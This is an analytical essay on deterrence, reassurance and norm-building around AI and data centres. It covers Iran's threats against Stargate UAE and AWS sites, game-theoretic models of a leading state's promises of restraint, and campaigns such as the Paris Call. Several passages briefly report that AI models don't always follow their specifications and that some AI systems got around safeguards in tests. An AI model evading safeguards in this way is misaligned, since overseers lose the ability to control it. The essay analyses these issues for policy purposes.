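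Harding's proposed policy would make the companies' losses a matter for the American government. This could deter Iran by making an attack riskier. But it would also limit Washington's options, because a cheap drone that damaged one warehouse of servers could force the government to choose between a wider war and an embarrassing retreat. Harding suggests leaving the list of protected companies vague, which would make a retreat easier but also leave Iran less sure which attacks would bring a response.

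### Whether the threat was about AI

The IRGC gave a reason connected with AI on 31 March, when it said that American information technology and AI companies were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". The American military uses AWS to run a version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military hasn't disclosed whether the March attacks affected its operations.

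There is reason to doubt that the Gulf sites were doing this work. The Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* (2026) cites researchers at Just Security, who noted that American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on military bases unless they have special authorisation. The researchers knew of no such authorisation for the Gulf. Stargate UAE wasn't yet operating in April, so it can't have been helping to choose targets then.

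Iran's other targets suggest that it was looking for expensive assets with American connections. The 18 companies included Boeing, JPMorgan and Tesla. Iran also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions in neighbouring countries, which Goldman describes as a strategy of responding to military strength by causing economic harm. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* treats data centres as the same kind of target as the pipelines and oil fields that Iran and its allies attacked in earlier conflicts.

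AI made Stargate valuable and famous, and gave Iran an argument for calling it a military target. But a threat against a $30 billion refinery would have worked in much the same way. Iran demanded that the United States spare Iranian power plants, not that anyone stop developing AI, so we can't infer from this case whether the sabotage threats that MAIM relies on would restrain a country seeking superintelligence.

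### Whether the threat worked

The video's threat to Stargate could have added a little to the pressure on Washington to agree to the ceasefire that came five days later, but nobody outside the American government can say how much. Iran acknowledged no attack on its power infrastructure until July, so the United States may well have held back from attacking it in April. But Pakistan was already mediating, and had proposed a 45-day ceasefire on 5 April. Both sides also had aims unrelated to data centres. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a June agreement about enriched uranium, sanctions, oil sales and the Strait of Hormuz.

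By July the threat had not prevented attacks on Iran's power infrastructure. Whether Iran then carried it out depends on whether an unfinished power plant counts as a power plant. Sputnik International's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) reported that the IRGC said it was retaliating for strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. If that site counts, Iran did attack an American company's data centre in response, as Zolfaghari had said it would, but chose Amazon's instead of Stargate. The next day, according to PressTV's *Attacks on Iran’s power plants will cut electricity to US allies* (2026), an Iranian general was still warning of what would happen if the United States attacked power plants, which suggests that Iran didn't think its condition had been fully met.

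This ambiguity limits what anyone can learn from Stargate's survival. Suppose an observer had thought it 50% likely that Iran would attack the site if its condition was met. If Iran certainly considered the condition met, the absence of an attack would show that the threat was empty. If there was only a 50% chance that Iran considered it met, the observer should still think it 33% likely that the threat was real. Iran may also have wanted to attack Stargate but doubted that its missiles would get through.

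The clearest effects were on the UAE's plans. In May, Soliman (2026) argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran had meant to make people hesitate to invest there and had failed. By September, Reuters' sources expected the UAE to spread most of its planned 5-gigawatt campus over several sites, though the first phase would continue with added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and OpenAI reported good progress, but the Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease. The video probably had little influence on the redesign, since Emirati officials had begun their review about a month before Zolfaghari spoke, soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at its neighbours.

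## How a stronger state can answer a warning with reassurance

The UAE responded to Iran's threats by planning interceptors and underground buildings. A government that receives a warning can also try to remove the sender's reason for attacking. If a weaker state threatens to sabotage an AI project because it fears domination, the leading state could promise not to use the project's results against the weaker state.

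Schelling argued that a threat works only if compliance brings safety, and this applies to both governments. The weaker state has to convince the leader that complying will keep the leader's data centres safe, while the leader has to convince the weaker state that not carrying out the threat is safe.

The United States failed to reassure China in 1950. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro cite Thomas Christensen's argument that the American advance across the 38th parallel in Korea convinced Mao Zedong of America's aggressive intent. Mao dismissed later American promises of restraint.

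### Why strength makes a promise harder to believe

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imagined crisis set in 2025. China demanded recognition of its sovereignty over islands administered by Japan. It threatened "active measures" if the United States refused, but said it looked forward to peaceful relations. Participants read either that China had military superiority in the region or that the United States did. They also read either that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

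Chinese superiority made the threat 0.40 points more believable on a five-point scale, but made the assurance 0.18 points less believable. Keeping the deal with Vietnam made the assurance 0.34 points more believable and had no clear effect on the threat's believability.

This experiment also offers evidence on whether people read a weaker state's warning as less aggressive, because it varied the sender's strength but kept the demand the same. Participants thought a weaker China less likely to cause trouble after getting what it wanted, which fits the four-step argument better than Pomeroy's results do. But they also doubted its threat more and were more willing to refuse the demand, so weakness still left China worse off.

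The finding that one kept agreement mattered more than military superiority is encouraging for a state that leads in AI. But the American record is mixed. Cebul and colleagues note that before Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme, he asked more than once for a promise that Washington would not try to remove him from power, and got it. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime.

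### Promises about a future advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They identify two difficulties.

The power shift problem is that a state's behaviour today reveals little about what it would do with far more power. Today's penalties might also stop mattering. A fine that would hurt the United States now could seem trivial if AI made it many times richer.

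The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. Libya received its assurances from one American president and faced the intervention under another. A rival may also suspect that leaders will become more ambitious as they get closer to dominance.

Patell and Guest model these problems as a game between a leader and a rival. The leader may be aggressive, or it may be restrained and gain nothing from dominating the rival. Only the leader knows which type it is. The leader makes a promise backed by a penalty for breaking it, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to keep the promise.

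Suppose an attack would cost each side 30, and domination would cost the rival 100 and be worth 100 to an aggressive leader. If the rival attacks only when it hears no promise, the aggressive leader's payoffs are:

| What the aggressive leader does | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise, so the rival attacks | −30 | −30 |
| Promises and keeps its word | 0 | 0 |
| Promises and breaks its word | 80 | −20 |

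If the penalty for breaking a promise is 20, an aggressive leader makes the same promise as a restrained one, then breaks it once it has the advantage. A rival that understands this learns nothing from the promise, and will attack anyway if it already thought the leader was more than 30% likely to be aggressive. If the penalty is 120, an aggressive leader still makes the promise but is better off keeping it. The rival still can't tell which kind of leader it faces, but it can rely on the promise because either kind has reason to keep it.

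Spending money up front doesn't show a rival that a leader is restrained. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 to avoid an attack, but an aggressive one would pay up to 130, because avoiding the attack would also allow a gain of 100 later. When states make threats, a willingness to pay shows that they care about the dispute, but here the leader willing to pay most is the one the rival has most reason to fear.

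An aggressive leader would reveal itself only in unusual circumstances. It would have to prefer immediate war to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it expected the rival to catch up and become dangerous. The penalty for breaking the promise would also have to be at least 130, so that breaking it was no better than fighting.

Now suppose today's leaders are certainly restrained, but each year there is a 10% chance that aggressive leaders permanently replace them. The risk of replacement is 27% over three years and 34% over four. A rival that attacks when this risk exceeds 30% would hold back if the decisive advantage was three years away, but would attack if it was four years away. A penalty of 120 would restrain the new leaders too, unless they valued dominance at more than 120. The type shift problem is therefore worst for promises that depend on the character of the people making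 them.

### Why growing power helps threats but weakens promises

As a state grows more powerful, its rivals may believe its threats more and its promises less. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains this by asking what a dishonest state would do in each case.

A hostile state that expects to become stronger has good reason to cooperate for now, because other states can still stop its rise. A peaceful state would cooperate too, so cooperation is only weak evidence that a state is peaceful. But if a rising state cares little about a dispute, it will usually give way and avoid a fight while it is still relatively weak. A threat from a rising state is therefore probably sincere, and the state will become more willing to fight as its power grows.

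Honest promises also tend to require a greater sacrifice than honest threats. A state that intends to fight can show its resolve by mobilising troops it would need anyway, but a peaceful state that disarms to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to others. If the United States gave up AI cyberweapons to reassure China, for example, it would also have fewer to use against Russia. A sincere leader may therefore offer only a small concession, which an aggressive one can easily copy.

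Rivals may also misjudge which goal explains a state's behaviour. In a dispute over known differences, a state benefits from saying what it cares about most. Yoder gives the example of the United States in the 1960s, which tried to make its commitment to Berlin more believable by acknowledging that it would back down over Czechoslovakia. A hostile state trying to seem harmless would rather hide its priorities, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its aggression as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans. AI makes harmless explanations easy to offer, because the same data centre could help discover medicines and design weapons.

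Yoder leaves open the possibility that reassurance can work. Formal models suggest that promises made during a power shift can prevent a preventive war between states with compatible goals, though not all costly rivalry short of war. The state falling behind can also make promises more informative by opposing the rising state to a limited extent, however that state behaves. A hostile rising state then has less to gain by pretending to be friendly.

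### What the leader could offer

Patell and Guest consider measures that range from public statements to technology that doesn't yet exist.

| Measure | What already exists | What would have to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitments | General pledges to respect sovereignty, such as the UN Charter | A promise about the use of powerful AI |
| Rules written into AI systems | Developers' specifications of how models should behave | Rules on sovereignty, and models that reliably follow them |
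| Hardware limits | Proposed designs | Working hardware, which may take several years |
| Institutional checks | Congressional oversight of war and covert action | Tighter laws and procedures |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Partial precedents, such as locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches | Most of the technology, and ways to verify it |

A public commitment is the easiest measure to adopt, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefited. The experimental evidence is mixed. Yoder cites work by Takei and Paolino that failed to replicate earlier evidence of such punishment, while Patell and Guest cite a later experiment by Takei that supports the earlier finding. Foreign governments may have no way to punish a state with a decisive advantage.

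Other official statements could also undermine a promise of restraint. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* quotes the Trump administration's National Security Strategy as saying AI "will decide the future of military power." A Chinese official would have to weigh the promise against that sentence. Regular talks could help more than a single declaration, because each meeting would give the rival newer evidence about the leader's aims.

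Rules could require AI models to refuse requests that would violate another country's sovereignty. But models don't always follow their specifications, users find ways around refusals, and anyone with a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove its safeguards. Such rules would do little to stop a determined government. They would be more useful if the government had to announce any change to them, because the rival could then treat their removal as a warning.

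Hardware limits would build the restriction into the chips that run AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two kinds of guarantee that could reassure rivals. The first would keep AI development from significantly changing the balance of power among major states. The second would allow the balance to change but protect other states' sovereignty, in particular by leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. A leading state is more likely to accept the second, because it could keep its lead. But an AI system that can't attack anyone might still do research that leads to a new weapon.

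Institutional checks would make it harder for a president to use a decisive advantage suddenly or secretly. Congress could require consultation before any attack and tighten the rules that let a president tell only a few legislators about covert action. The law would need to cover attacks by AI-designed weapons, which might take an hour and involve no soldiers. A bill introduced in 2014 defined significant armed conflict in a way that would exclude such an attack, because the operation had to involve members of the armed forces and last, or be expected to last, more than a week. Even a well-drafted law would reassure a rival only if the rival expected the president to obey it.

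### Removing the option to attack

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to dominate its rivals later. The leader might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for this, or that have them but refuse to use them even when their operators ask. If rivals were certain the guarantee worked, they would not need to trust the leader's intentions.

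That certainty would be hard to provide. Inspectors would have to show that every known system met the conditions and that no secret system existed, which might mean tracking computing power across the United States. The guarantee would also have to cover any inventions or later AI systems that the AI helped create. Patell and Guest warn that locking in an AI system's behaviour for generations could be dangerous, because developers might need to correct its goals and someone could lock in harmful ones.

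A state could build limits into the weapons themselves. An "active shield" would be a weapon that fires only after an enemy attacks. Its owner might try to make it register an attack that hadn't happened, and the enemy might try to hide a real one from it. A simpler limit would disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace, because the missile would only need to detect its location, not determine who had started a war.

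Another proposal would leave a state able to break its promise but raise the penalty for doing so. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. In the earlier game, they would have to be worth at least 100 to restrain an aggressive leader. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would then have to overcome the host and the rival at the same time.

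Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States seems very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. They describe the most ambitious measures as options for a future in which the risk of preventive war is much greater.

### Objections to promising restraint

Patell and Guest argue that these promises, which critics might call a needless concession to an adversary, are meant to protect the United States from a very destructive war, and that it would give up only the ability to threaten its rivals' survival. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. Their argument is persuasive only if there is a real risk that China would attack, since otherwise the United States would be accepting limits for little benefit. Rivals might also use threats to demand further promises, and Patell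 and Guest leave open how to confine these demands to reasonable ones, such as respect for sovereignty.

Rivals may suspect that the leader is talking about restraint to gain time. In Patell and Guest's game, they usually have good reason to, because an aggressive leader makes the same promise as a restrained one. The game's solution is to use penalties or limits that would work on either kind of leader. Yoder adds that an arms control agreement is good evidence of a state's peaceful aims only if it favours the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. By that standard, Amodei's proposal to slow AI while tightening chip controls on China was poor reassurance.

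Another objection is that private companies, not the American government, develop the most powerful AI. Patell and Guest answer that the government can buy what the companies build, and that the Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also see a company's abilities as part of the state's power. Chinese military researchers, for example, connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, with American state power.

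This explains why a rival would want a promise from Washington, but not why it should expect that promise to bind the companies. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that autonomous weapons were a sticking point in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A rival might therefore want commitments from both the government and the companies, and a way to check each.

### How much reassurance is enough

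Patell and Guest think a promise would be hardest to believe if rivals were sure both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage against them. Real governments are likely to be less certain. Delaney, for example, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts about how capable language models can become.

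Suppose a rival would attack if it thought the chance of domination was above 30%. It thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader would then get it, and an 80% chance that the leader would use it to dominate others. Multiplied together, these give a 39% chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If the leader's promises lower the last estimate to 60%, the chance of domination falls to 29% and the rival holds back, even though it still thinks the leader would probably use a decisive advantage to dominate others.

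The leader has to be careful about how it makes such promises, because new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that it expects to have these weapons soon. If this raised the first figure from 70% to 95%, the chance of domination would return to 40%, its level before the promise.

A promise may also need to work only for a limited time. If a rival expects to catch up in three years, the United States could leave chips abroad until then, and the rival would not have to believe that American restraint would last forever.

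## How warnings become norms when power is unequal

States that cannot threaten a great power often put their hopes in norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave. They raise an alarm, propose a rule and try to make ignoring it embarrassing. A norm covers every state that accepts it and can outlast the leaders who first agreed to it, whereas a promise of restraint from Washington would cover only American conduct, and a later president could break it.

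### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the spread of a norm into three stages. First, advocates persuade a few governments to adopt it. Many norms never get further, but if enough governments adopt one, it reaches a tipping point and enters a "cascade", in which others join to be seen as respectable members of the group. Finally, states follow the norm out of habit and stop debating it.

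The campaign for women's suffrage took more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over 20 states. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, and by December, 124 supported the treaty. In both cases, adoption sped up once about a third of the world's states had accepted the norm, though Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a good theory of why.

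Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if a norm can't achieve its purpose without that state's support. Countries that neither made nor used land mines were not critical to the ban. But France and Britain produced them, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped start the cascade. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

A state that breaks a norm can still show that the norm exists by trying to justify itself. The United States felt obliged to explain why it needed land mines in South Korea, which it would not have done if nobody had thought them wrong.

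### Weak advocates and strong states

International organisations can use money and other leverage to make weak states comply. Advocates who want a powerful state to change can rarely coerce it, so they have to persuade it.

Most rules about frontier AI also benefit less than a land mine ban does from having many states join. Each army that gives up land mines makes some ground safer, whatever other armies do. But if 100 countries without an advanced AI laboratory banned a dangerous kind of training run, there would be just as many dangerous runs as before. The United States and China are both critical states for most of these rules, so a cascade that left them out would achieve little.

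Social pressure may be weaker too. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that are insecure about their standing to embrace new norms most eagerly, and a country that leads the world in AI has less reason to feel insecure. Small states have still led before. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, and Britain and the United States followed 10 to 20 years later. But unlike New Zealand's reform, a limit on frontier AI would not work without American cooperation.

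### Ireland's alarm about nuclear weapons

In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began a campaign at the United Nations against the spread of nuclear weapons, introducing a resolution every year until 1961. According to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, the resolutions treated their spread as an urgent problem that could multiply Cold War tensions. Ireland was raising an alarm, since it had no nuclear weapons and was not threatening to build any.

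The Irish Times' *Disarmament discussions* summarises the 1961 resolution as a call for an agreement in which nuclear states would not export weapons or know-how and other states would promise not to make or acquire them. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and Ireland was the first country to sign it, according to *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs.

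Ireland may have succeeded because it had no arsenal to protect, which led the great powers to trust it. The United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to suspect a plan that came from the other. The 1961 vote was the first time they had voted the same way on arms control at the UN, according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*, and Ireland was the resolution's only sponsor.

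But Ireland had no arsenal in 1958 either, and the US State Department at first called its proposal "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it. Ireland's lack of weapons therefore can't explain why the American position changed. But John F. Kennedy's administration was more willing to work with Aiken, and the text of the proposal had also changed. *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin* (Ronan, 1961), by an Irish diplomat, records that the delegation's earlier draft would have had the nuclear powers promise "not to give nuclear weapons to non-nuclear States". The final version asked them not to relinquish control of the weapons, which left the United States free to keep its own in allied countries.

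This supports the other reading, that Ireland succeeded because the superpowers wanted the rule, which would let them keep their weapons while other states gave up the right to build any. The Irish Times' *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*, written by a member of the Irish delegation, calls the resolution only a first step, after which the major powers negotiated for seven years. Aiken seems to have held much the same view. According to a summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he considered the superpowers' will paramount and didn't want to delay the treaty over finer points once they had agreed.

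Still, Washington had resisted the rule, so the superpowers had not both wanted it all along. Ireland kept pressing the proposal until an American government was ready for it, and had a text that both sides could accept. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Extract from Memo. for Govt. dated 13/11/1964* (1964) shows that the Irish government regarded the 1961 resolution as the basic plan for the eventual treaty, though a government may overrate its own contribution. Probably Ireland affected when the rule arrived and how it was worded, while the superpowers decided whether there would be one.

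The resolution's adoption also concealed some disagreement. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the Assembly adopted it by acclamation, without counting votes, which let Ireland sidestep French objections. The delegate who wrote in The Irish Times instead recalls a unanimous vote that left no room for reservations. France and China didn't join the treaty until 1992.

Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but so do American alliances, which gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own weapons.

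### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no similar pledge.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council in November 2026 that combining AI with nuclear command systems was "a recipe for catastrophe" and said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). But four nuclear powers had accepted this rule at least two years earlier. In this case, the states that had to comply were also among the norm's main advocates.

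The four governments probably gave up little by pledging to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Leaders dislike handing such decisions to a machine, and none of the four is known to have cancelled a system because of its pledge. The Biden-Xi statement also still allows AI to influence the decision. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had misread radar data would still have made the decision personally. The three Western governments also pledged human control over actions critical to informing the decision, but outsiders can't easily check whether they comply.

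The pledges could still matter later. A government that had promised human control would have to explain a switch to automatic launch, and it would find it harder to convince others that its nuclear threat was automated. Russia, which inherited the Soviet Dead Hand system, has kept the option of automatic launch open. As the weaker side against NATO, it may also value automation more than the United States does.

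### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The states with the most to give up have resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. Guterres, the pope and the Red Cross called for such rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a rulebook before a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026.

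About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The conference agreed to develop rules within two years but left open whether they would be binding. Activists accused both the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language, though advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, according to ABC News. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats spent hours of the final night arguing over a few words.

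Support had passed the one-third mark long before, so the number of supporting states was not the problem. The convention that hosted the talks has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Even if each had a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all 128 would agree only 28% of the time.

Some observers and former military officers therefore suggest negotiating elsewhere, as the supporters of the land mine ban did. A hundred countries could sign a treaty without waiting for Russia or the United States. The treaty wouldn't bind the largest producers, but they might still have to justify their weapons, as the United States had to justify its mines in Korea.

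The talks show little sign so far of having changed military behaviour. Activists say armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not in large numbers. That gives the advocates a reason to hurry, because governments will find such weapons much harder to give up once they have built their forces around them.

### The Paris Call and Guterres's proposal

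Concern about AI in general has spread fast among governments. Three leaders raised it during the General Assembly's main week in 2017, and 135 did in 2026, about 70% of the UN's members, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). However, mentioning a danger in a speech doesn't commit a government to anything.

Far fewer states have backed specific measures. In September 2026, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which warned that AI systems had been getting around safeguards in tests. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

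The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to work on common methods for evaluating frontier models and on sharing warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build in ways to shut down their models. They say they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a good deal of discretion.

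The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as the declaration's signatories. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States or China, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta also did not sign. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

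Advocates can sometimes bypass a government that won't listen. Finnemore and Sikkink mention environmental campaigners who pressured McDonald's over its packaging instead of lobbying for a law. The Paris Call similarly won signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, although the US government did not join. If these companies kept their promises, the declaration would cover much of the world's most advanced AI, but not Google's models or China's. A company that found its promises expensive to keep could also point out that its competitors had never made them. It is too early to know whether any signatory has changed its behaviour.

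Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres went further. He urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). No government has yet taken on an obligation as a result, and the proposal will lose its most prominent advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026). The American approach is very different. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the agreement President Donald Trump reached with AI executives in September relied mainly on self-regulation.

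### Do strong states accept only what suits them?

A simple explanation for these outcomes is that strong states accept a norm when they give up little by doing so or when it binds their rivals. The table applies this explanation to all four cases, using rough judgements of how much the strong states gave up.

| Proposed norm | Cost to the strong states | Would it restrain their rivals? | Their response |
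|---|---|---|---|
| No spread of nuclear weapons | Low, once the wording let them station weapons abroad | Yes, it would stop new nuclear powers from emerging | The United States and the Soviet Union accepted |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Low, but perhaps higher for Russia | Partly, since nobody can easily check | The United States, Britain, France and China accepted, but Russia has not |
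| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | High | Yes, if inspectors could check the software | The United States and Russia opposed them |
| The Paris Call | Low | No, unless the rival also signed | The United States and China did not sign |

The first three cases fit fairly well, although Russia's silence on human control fits only if automation is worth more to Russia than to the others. Inferring this value from the silence would be circular, because any refusal would then confirm the explanation, but Dead Hand gives some independent reason to believe it.

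The Paris Call has no deadlines or penalties, so a state that accepts norms that demand little should have been willing to sign it, yet neither the United States nor China did. Washington may have feared that a loose declaration would grow into binding oversight, or disliked the idea of outsiders judging American models. China's reasons may have been different. But in September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which also demanded little and which each would enter only if the other did. Perhaps a leading state also wants to see its main rival take the same step, even when a norm demands little.

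Finnemore and Sikkink offer the competing explanation that some norms are inherently more persuasive than others. They cite research suggesting that norms spread more easily if they protect innocent people from bodily harm and if the causal link between the act and the harm is short. By that standard, a rule against machines that kill without human control should spread more easily than a rule about evaluating models, whose dangers are harder to picture. The rule against such machines has won far more support among states in general, but it has met open opposition among the strongest military powers. A norm's appeal may therefore explain which states support it better than it explains whether the critical states accept it.

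Self-interest doesn't explain everything either. France and Britain supported the land mine treaty, which meant giving up a weapon they produced, and states granted women the vote without any obvious strategic benefit. Four cases are also too few to settle the question, especially since we already know their outcomes.

If the explanation is broadly right, advocates of an AI norm face an awkward choice between terms that would attract the leading powers and terms that other countries would accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted the superpowers partly because its duties were unequal. A similar AI treaty would let the United States and China keep their most advanced systems while barring all other countries from building them. Many of the countries now raising the alarm would object. At the Barbados summit, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able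 to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. The 1968 treaty gave non-nuclear states a comparable concession by promising them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

### When attacks start to seem normal

A norm can also weaken, or a permissive one can replace it. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that repeated behaviour can become habit, and this could happen with harmful conduct as well as good. If governments threaten or attack the same kind of target often enough, others may come to expect it and stop objecting.

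Data centres are a possible example, since both Iran and the United States attacked them in 2026. Iran justified its strikes by claiming that the sites had military uses. By the justification test, this suggests that an expectation against attacking civilian property still exists, because otherwise Iran would not have needed to justify the strikes. But Iran was also claiming an exception for data centres that help an enemy's armed forces. Commercial clouds often serve many customers, so a broad reading of that exception could cover a large share of the world's data centres.

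The American strike on a data centre in Iran makes it harder for the United States to argue that such buildings are off limits. The UAE's plans to protect its data centres suggest that it now treats attacks on them as a risk to prepare for, though a government would take the same precautions even if it considered such attacks outrageous.

One war is not enough to establish a norm. The evidence would be stronger if similar attacks occurred in an unrelated conflict, attackers stopped giving reasons, or neutral governments said nothing. MAIM's supporters want something close to such a norm for dangerous AI projects, because they hope rivals will agree in advance on escalating steps of sabotage. That might make a weaker state's threat more believable, since the state would expect less condemnation for carrying it out. But other states could use the same precedent to justify attacking a data centre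 that only served banks and hospitals.

A rule protecting data centres would need advocates, and the Paris Call contains no commitment on the subject. Their success could depend largely on what people compare data centres to. Opponents of chemical weapons benefited from the association with poison, which states had already prohibited. CSIS has compared data centres to pipelines and oil fields, which armies have attacked for decades. If that comparison prevails, further strikes will probably seem unremarkable. Advocates would do better to draw attention to the hospitals that lose their records when a data centre burns.
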